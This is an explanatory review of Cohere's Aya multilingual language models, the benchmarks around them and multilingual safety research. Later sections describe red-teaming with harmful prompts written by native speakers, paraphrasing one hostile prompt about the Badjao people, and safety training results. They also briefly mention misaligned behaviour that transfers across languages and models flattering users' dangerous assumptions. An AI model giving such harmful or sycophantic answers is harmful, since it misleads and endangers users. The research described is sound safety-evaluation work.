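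| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Gemma3-4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests, 66 languages | 86.9 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Translation, 66 languages | 43.5 | 38.9 | 36.1 |
| Maths word problems, 35 languages | 52.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge, 42 languages | 44.9 | 45.3 | 54.8 |

Tiny Aya writes and translates better than its rivals but does worse on knowledge and maths. Its scores also vary less between languages. Their standard deviation on open-ended requests was 6.2 points, against 24.9 for Gemma and 18.3 for Qwen. In African languages, Tiny Aya came first even in maths, with 39.2% against Gemma's 17.6%.

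These results come from the developer, though Salamanca and colleagues do report where the model did worse than its rivals. The open-ended test deserves the most caution. They created its prompts with the same translation systems they used for the training data, so the phrasing may have been closer to Tiny Aya's training data than to its rivals'. GPT-4.1, rather than native speakers, graded the answers.

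### The Expedition programme

Soon after the release, Cohere started Expedition Tiny Aya, a research programme in which teams around the world built things with the model. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) presents 13 projects, including several on safety. Three of the applied ones are:

- DocuNative, which answers newcomers' questions about official paperwork and keeps the documents on the user's own device. The team found that retrieval depended heavily on whether the question and the document were in the same language.
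- Kids Companion, a voice assistant for children that works offline. It combines Tiny Aya with speech recognition and a synthetic voice.
- Tiny Facade, which turns requests in dozens of languages into commands for other software. The team compressed the model heavily so that it could run on Android phones.

A small model that runs offline makes sense for all three, and a larger one on a server would defeat the purpose of at least the first two. But Cohere set up the programme, supplied a mentor for each of the 13 projects and wrote the report, so this isn't independent use. Cohere gives no user numbers for any of the projects.

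The report also describes some projects more favourably than their own teams do. It cites "surprisingly strong results" for a project that added image understanding to the model, but Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya Vision*, the team's own post, says the results come from an unfinished first version. The Conference on Language Modeling gave stronger outside recognition when it accepted the research behind Tiny Aya for its 2026 meeting, though that is a judgement on the research and doesn't show that people use the model.

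### Independent tests and uses

The most informative outside test comes from the University of Groningen. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, gave models pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differed in one word ending, which made one of them ungrammatical. A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for three of the pretrained models, before any tuning:

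| Amount of web text in the language | Tiny Aya (3.35B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most (7 languages) | 97.6% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| High (38) | 88.0% | 91.9% | 97.8% |
| Middle (20) | 74.1% | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| Little or none (36) | 62.1% | 65.0% | 68.6% |

Chen and Jumelet find Tiny Aya competitive for its size but "heavily skewed towards high resource languages", despite Cohere's claims of balance. The bottom row is a slightly unfair test of those claims because it includes dead languages such as Gothic, which Tiny Aya was never meant to cover. The middle row is more worrying because Tiny Aya trails Llama the most there, and the group includes Gujarati and Welsh, both of which Tiny Aya supports. But tuning the model into an assistant lowered its score in the bottom group by only 0.3 points, compared with an average of 2.8 across the six model families. Grammar is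 only one part of what Cohere tested, so a model could still write more useful answers than its score here suggests.

Researchers outside the Expedition have also begun to use Tiny Aya as a standard model in their studies. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) includes it in tests of summarising a text in another language. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) uses it as a translator alongside Google Translate and NLLB. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes Aya Expanse as one of eight models. These studies show that researchers consider the models worth comparing, but not how many people rely on them.

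Aya Expanse does poorly in Burmese, one of the languages dropped when the line narrowed from Aya-101's 101 languages to 23. On *BURMESE-SAN* (2026), an outside set of tests in Burmese, Aya Expanse 32B scored 6.44 overall, while the slightly smaller Gemma 2 27B scored 23.97. Tiny Aya covers Burmese again.

### The Aya line in late 2026

Cohere still maintains Aya. In June 2026, Cohere's *Aya Family of Models* listed Aya Vision, Aya Expanse and Tiny Aya as the main models, leaving out Aya-101 and Aya 23. In early December, the four tuned versions of Tiny Aya were still available through Cohere's API, according to its *Tiny Aya* documentation. Cohere's website also lists a separate translation model, North Small Translate, so it does not rely on Aya alone for multilingual work.

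The newest additions are two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Cohere Labs designed En-Thinker to reason in English and reply in the user's language, and L2-Thinker to do both in the user's language. En-Thinker's page showed seven downloads on 10 September 2026, most likely because the model had just come out. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), a paper on these models, reports that En-Thinker beats Qwen3.5-4B in Amharic (74% to 70%) and Bengali (84% to 75%) but trails it by 12 to 14 points in Arabic, German and Chinese.

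Aya no longer stands out for the number of languages it covers, as it did in 2024. Salamanca and colleagues note that Gemma3-4B supports more than 140 languages and Qwen3.5-4B supports 201 languages and dialects, while Tiny Aya supports 70. Tiny Aya's remaining advantage is the quality of its writing in the smaller languages it covers, and most of the evidence for that still comes from Cohere.

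## What Aya changed in multilingual evaluation and safety research

Besides models and training data, Cohere's lab and its partners have published several tests for multilingual models and a set of harmful prompts for checking their safety. If outside researchers run these tests or cite the papers, that is evidence of influence. Follow-up work by the same people shows only that they continued their research. Some of the change since 2024 would probably have happened anyway, because other groups were working on the same problems, some of them before Aya.

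### The Aya Evaluation Suite

In early 2024, most multilingual tests asked a model to choose among given answers. Singh and colleagues wanted to see how models handle open-ended requests, such as brainstorming or planning, so they released a suite of prompts in three parts:

| Part | Languages | Prompts per language | Where the prompts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 250 | Volunteers' pairs, held back from training |
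| Machine-translated | 101 | 200 | Databricks' Dolly, translated by NLLB |
| Human-corrected | 6 | 200 | The same translations, edited by professionals |

For the translated part, two reviewers read 500 English prompts and removed those that depended on local knowledge, such as one about which Australian cities lie on which coast. They kept prompts such as "Is art useless?"

The "Bleak or Weary" question shows why the third part exists. NLLB's Spanish translation lost the reference to a fish. The professional editors restored it by changing the translation to "Alburno o Cansado", but this spoils the puzzle, because the English question is tricky due to "bleak" also being an adjective, which "alburno" isn't. Singh and colleagues accept that even a correctly translated question may not work well in another language.

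For about 90 of the 101 languages, the suite has only the uncorrected translations. A bad answer in Khmer, for example, may come from a weak model or a garbled question. Singh and colleagues warn about this and sensibly recommend reporting the translated results together with one of the other two parts, but doing so doesn't make the Khmer score more reliable.

### Global MMLU

MMLU is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, taken from English-language sources. Developers often machine-translate it and report their models' scores as a measure of multilingual ability. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) examined what such scores measure. Shivalika Singh, the first author, also led the Aya Dataset paper, and Cohere's lab worked on the study with more than a dozen other institutions.

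About 200 paid and volunteer annotators read a sample of 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject. They marked a question as culturally sensitive if answering it required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. At least three people read each question, and a question kept the label if at least half of them agreed. By this measure, 28% were culturally sensitive. Most of the questions tied to one region (84.9%) concerned North America or Europe, and most of those tied to one culture (86.5%) concerned the West, mainly the United States.

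The researchers then ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample, and again on just the culturally neutral questions and just the culturally sensitive ones. An average of 3.4 models changed place on the neutral questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones. The researchers concluded that developers should report the two scores separately.

The recommendation is sound, but the ranking result is weaker evidence of cultural bias than it looks. Neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so the ranking of models on them would resemble the overall ranking anyway. The two groups of questions also differ in subject. More than half of the sensitive questions are from the humanities and about 3% are from science and technology, so a model that is good at history would rise on them regardless of how many cultures it knows. Cohere's own Aya Expanse and Command R models tended to rise on the sensitive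 questions, but those questions are largely about the United States, so the rise is weak evidence of how well the models know other cultures.

Global MMLU also offers better translations, in 42 languages including English, though the improvement is uneven. Singh and colleagues started from Google Translate. Professionals corrected its output in four languages, volunteers corrected some of it in 11, and 16 languages were left as machine translations. For the other ten, the team used professional translations that OpenAI had already published. A language counted as community-translated if it had at least 50 human-translated questions out of about 14,000. Volunteers edited an average of 362 per language, so most of the Telugu version, for example, is still machine-translated. A smaller version, Global MMLU Lite, has 400 questions in each of 15 languages, and people translated or corrected all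 the non-English questions.

### Do translated tests match what users think?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, tested Global MMLU from outside. Wu worked at the Chinese company Alibaba, and several of the others were at universities. They ranked 30 models by their scores on various tests and compared this with the models' ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In the table, 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical and 0 that they were unrelated:

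| Test | Chinese | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, machine-translated | 0.473 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.345 | 0.303 |
| Global MMLU | 0.487 | 0.422 | 0.395 | 0.349 | 0.331 |
| ARC (science questions), machine-translated | 0.818 | 0.735 | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.803 |
| CMMLU (original Chinese exams) | 0.682 | – | – | – | – |

Wu and colleagues argue that translating English tests isn't enough, and that tests should come from the places where people speak the language. Their evidence is that CMMLU matched Chinese users' votes much better than Global MMLU did. But this comparison covers only one language, and ARC, which was translated from English with Google Translate, matched the votes even better than CMMLU. Translation therefore can't be the main reason Global MMLU matched them so poorly. The subject matter is a likelier cause. Writing tasks made up 30% to 45%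 of user requests in the chat logs Wu and colleagues studied, and multiple-choice exams in law or accounting weren't designed to measure writing.

They also credit Global MMLU's better translations for its lead over plain MMLU. That lead is at most 0.028, which is too small to mean much with 30 models.

Still, the study is an example of outsiders directly reusing Aya's work. Within months of Global MMLU's release, Wu and colleagues included it among eight "widely used" tests. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026), a quality study of translated European tests, also cites Global MMLU. But Aya's researchers didn't start the move away from translation. Wu and colleagues reviewed 2,024 studies from 2021 to 2024 and found that 61.4% used material originally written in the language tested.

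### Local exams instead of translations

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) presents a test made from exams that people sit in their own countries. The team collected 197,243 questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages and 52 countries. These range from school and university exams to medical licensing exams and driving tests. EPFL, a Swiss university, led the work together with Cohere For AI and its volunteer community. Native speakers checked the questions that the team extracted. About 40% of the questions came from sets that other groups had already published, including the Chinese exams in the table above.

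Only 34.4% of the questions were on subjects such as mathematics, where the answer is the same everywhere. Another 35.2% clearly depended on local law, procedure, history or culture, and the remaining 30.4% were in a catch-all group that might need some regional context. These shares are approximate because the researchers labelled whole exams, not single questions. GPT-4o had the highest score in 2024, at about 77%. Aya Expanse 32B scored 52%, but it supports only 23 languages, and the test doesn't include all of them.

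Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, have since extended the test to 91 languages and more than 220,000 questions. They class Global MMLU as US-centric. They also criticise tests that treat a language as if it were a place, since a question in Spanish about speed limits can have one answer in Mexico and another in Argentina. Their version therefore records the country, and it separates regional facts that are widely documented, including in English, from those found mainly in local sources. These are some of the scores, in per cent, where guessing would give 25:

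| Model | Widely documented regional facts | Facts mainly in local sources | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 57.2 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.5 | 36.1 | 45.1 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 35.9 | 30.1 | 34.9 |

Every model did worse on the local facts. The Aya models did badly overall, and Tiny Aya Global trailed Gemma 3 4B by ten points, although the two were almost level on the multiple-choice knowledge test that Cohere reported. INCLUDE-2.0 has many languages that Tiny Aya doesn't support, which may explain part of the gap. Models also had to reply with the letter of the right answer, so some of the lost points may be due to trouble with the format.

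The same study has stronger evidence against translating test questions than the Chinese comparison. When the researchers had GPT-5.5 translate the questions into English, Gemini's score fell from 79.7% to 71.2%, and its score on local facts fell from 75.2% to 63.3%. Either the translation damaged questions about local words and customs, or the model recalls such facts more easily in the local language. Most open-weight models did better in English, so a translated test would also have made the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

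INCLUDE-2.0 lists no Cohere affiliation, so this line of work no longer depends on the company's lab. But it isn't quite an example of Aya influencing outsiders, because Angelika Romanou is the first author of both versions of INCLUDE and the second author of *Global MMLU*. Several of her EPFL colleagues also worked on both versions of INCLUDE.

### AyaVisionBench

AyaVisionBench tests models that take images as well as text. It has 135 pairs of image and question in each of 23 languages, with 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of task, according to Hugging Face's *Aya Models*. The tasks include captioning, reading charts and turning screenshots into code. Because each task has only 15 examples per language, one answer changes the result for that task and language by almost seven percentage points.

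Cohere's lab released AyaVisionBench together with m-WildVision, a translation of 500 English prompts, and reported that its Aya Vision models beat larger rivals on both. The judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Equally Fluent in Many Languages*. These results are weak evidence of the models' quality, because the lab made both tests and relied on another language model to score the answers.

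*Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes SEA AYA, which reuses the test directly but still relies on translation from English. Annotators translated the 135 questions into Thai, Malay, Filipino, Tamil, Chinese and Burmese, working from machine-translated drafts with instructions to make the wording natural and culturally appropriate. *Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes an alternative closer to INCLUDE, with 20,911 exam questions, many with images, in 18 languages.

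### Harmful prompts from native speakers

Red-teaming means testing a model with prompts meant to bring out harmful answers. For languages other than English, researchers had mostly translated English prompts, which tend to cover the harms that Americans and Europeans worry about. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) had native speakers write new prompts. They collected 7,419, about 900 each in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino. Unlike the Aya Dataset's volunteers, these writers were paid.

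The writers worked from a list of harm categories, translated each prompt into English and labelled it "global" or "local". People anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as a request for help with suicide. Recognising a local harm takes knowledge of a particular culture or its history. One Filipino prompt is a question about why the Badjao should not be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine school system has left out, and a reader who didn't know this could miss how hostile the question is.

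About a third of the prompts are labelled local, but the share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The people who wrote the prompts also labelled them, so some of this variation may come from how they understood the instructions.

### The Alignment Prism experiment

Aakanksha and colleagues used the set to compare ways of making a model safer. They started with an early 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23 and the six languages that it shared with the prompts, which left out Serbian and Filipino. They made the training data in three steps:

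1. They took 100 prompts per language, half global and half local, and had Cohere's Command R+ write variations.
2. Command R+ and a larger Aya 23 model each answered, and GPT-4 chose the better answer.
3. They mixed the resulting 5,457 examples with 30,000 general ones, so that safety made up about 15% of the training.

One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model only on the preferred answers. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a fixed copy of the model from before the training.

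Supervised fine-tuning cut harmful answers by 56.6% on a translated set of prompts. Adding DPO afterwards gave a similar cut, 54.7%, and better answers to ordinary requests. On those requests, the model beat its original version 71% of the time, compared with 67.4% for fine-tuning alone. DPO alone did worse on both measures. Safety training therefore did not have to make the model less useful, which was a common worry.

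The researchers also trained versions on only one kind of harm. These are the shares of harmful answers from the models that had both fine-tuning and DPO:

| Safety examples in training | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on local harms alone worked best, even against global harms. This is the study's most interesting result and the best argument for paying native speakers to write prompts. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that the model learns something general about harm from either kind of example, and they call for more research. Their suggestion doesn't explain why adding global examples made the results worse.

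All these figures depend on GPT-4, which had also chosen the answers that the models trained on. When paid native speakers judged a sample, they found about twice as much harm:

| Model | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.8% | 56.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% |

GPT-4 and people agreed on only 66.8% of the original model's answers, so Aakanksha and colleagues are generous in describing the agreement as high. The improvement holds up, because people also saw harm fall by about half, but they still judged more than a quarter of the safer models' answers harmful.

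The gains also varied by language. Harmful answers fell by 79.0% in Arabic but by only 32.1% in French, where answers to local prompts became more harmful. The Aya project classifies all six languages as high-resource, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in languages with little data. *The Language Barrier* (2024), an earlier study, suggests the gains may be smaller there. It reports that safety training on translated data helped in high-resource languages but did little or nothing in low-resource ones.

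### Two Expedition projects on safety

Two teams in Cohere's Expedition Tiny Aya programme took up related questions in 2026. One studied prompts that mix languages, as many bilingual people do in conversation. Cohere reports that Tiny Aya's safety results on these prompts could differ markedly from its results on prompts in a single language, so tests that use one language at a time may miss problems.

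The other team asked whether unsafe behaviour that a model learns in one language shows up in another. They looked at patterns of activity inside the model associated with misaligned behaviour, and found signs that some of them carry over. The strength of the effect depended on the language pair.

Both accounts are Cohere's summaries from July 2026 and contain no figures. The second team had submitted its work to a conference but had not yet made it public. The findings are plausible, but for now they count as follow-up work by people connected to Aya.

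### Safety research elsewhere

Other groups had begun testing safety across languages before Aya's red-teaming set came out. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, a test in ten languages, and reported that widely used models gave more unsafe answers outside English. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) lists several newer tests and training methods from other teams. It also criticises existing tests for checking only whether a model refuses, since a model can do harm by going along with a user's dangerous assumption. The Badjao prompt, for example, contains such an assumption.

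Translating English prompts remains common because it is quick. One part of *MPO* (2025), a study of multilingual safety training, used 100 examples from an English safety dataset, translated with Google Translate.

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest account of the field. It reviews nearly 300 papers and finds a large gap between English and other languages. In 2024, 118 papers dealt only with English, while 35 covered other languages. Three of its five authors, Beyza Ermis, Marzieh Fadaee and Julia Kreutzer, were from Cohere's lab and had also worked on the Alignment Prism. Cohere's researchers made the same case to policymakers in two papers. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) is a primer on safety across languages and cultures, and *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin,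 Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) is a longer paper on the language gap.

Two papers from outside the survey's team cited it in the second half of 2026. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) examines how the downsides of safety training differ across languages, and *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) covers better ways to translate safety tests. The second also cites *All Languages Matter*, a source on the problem from outside Cohere.
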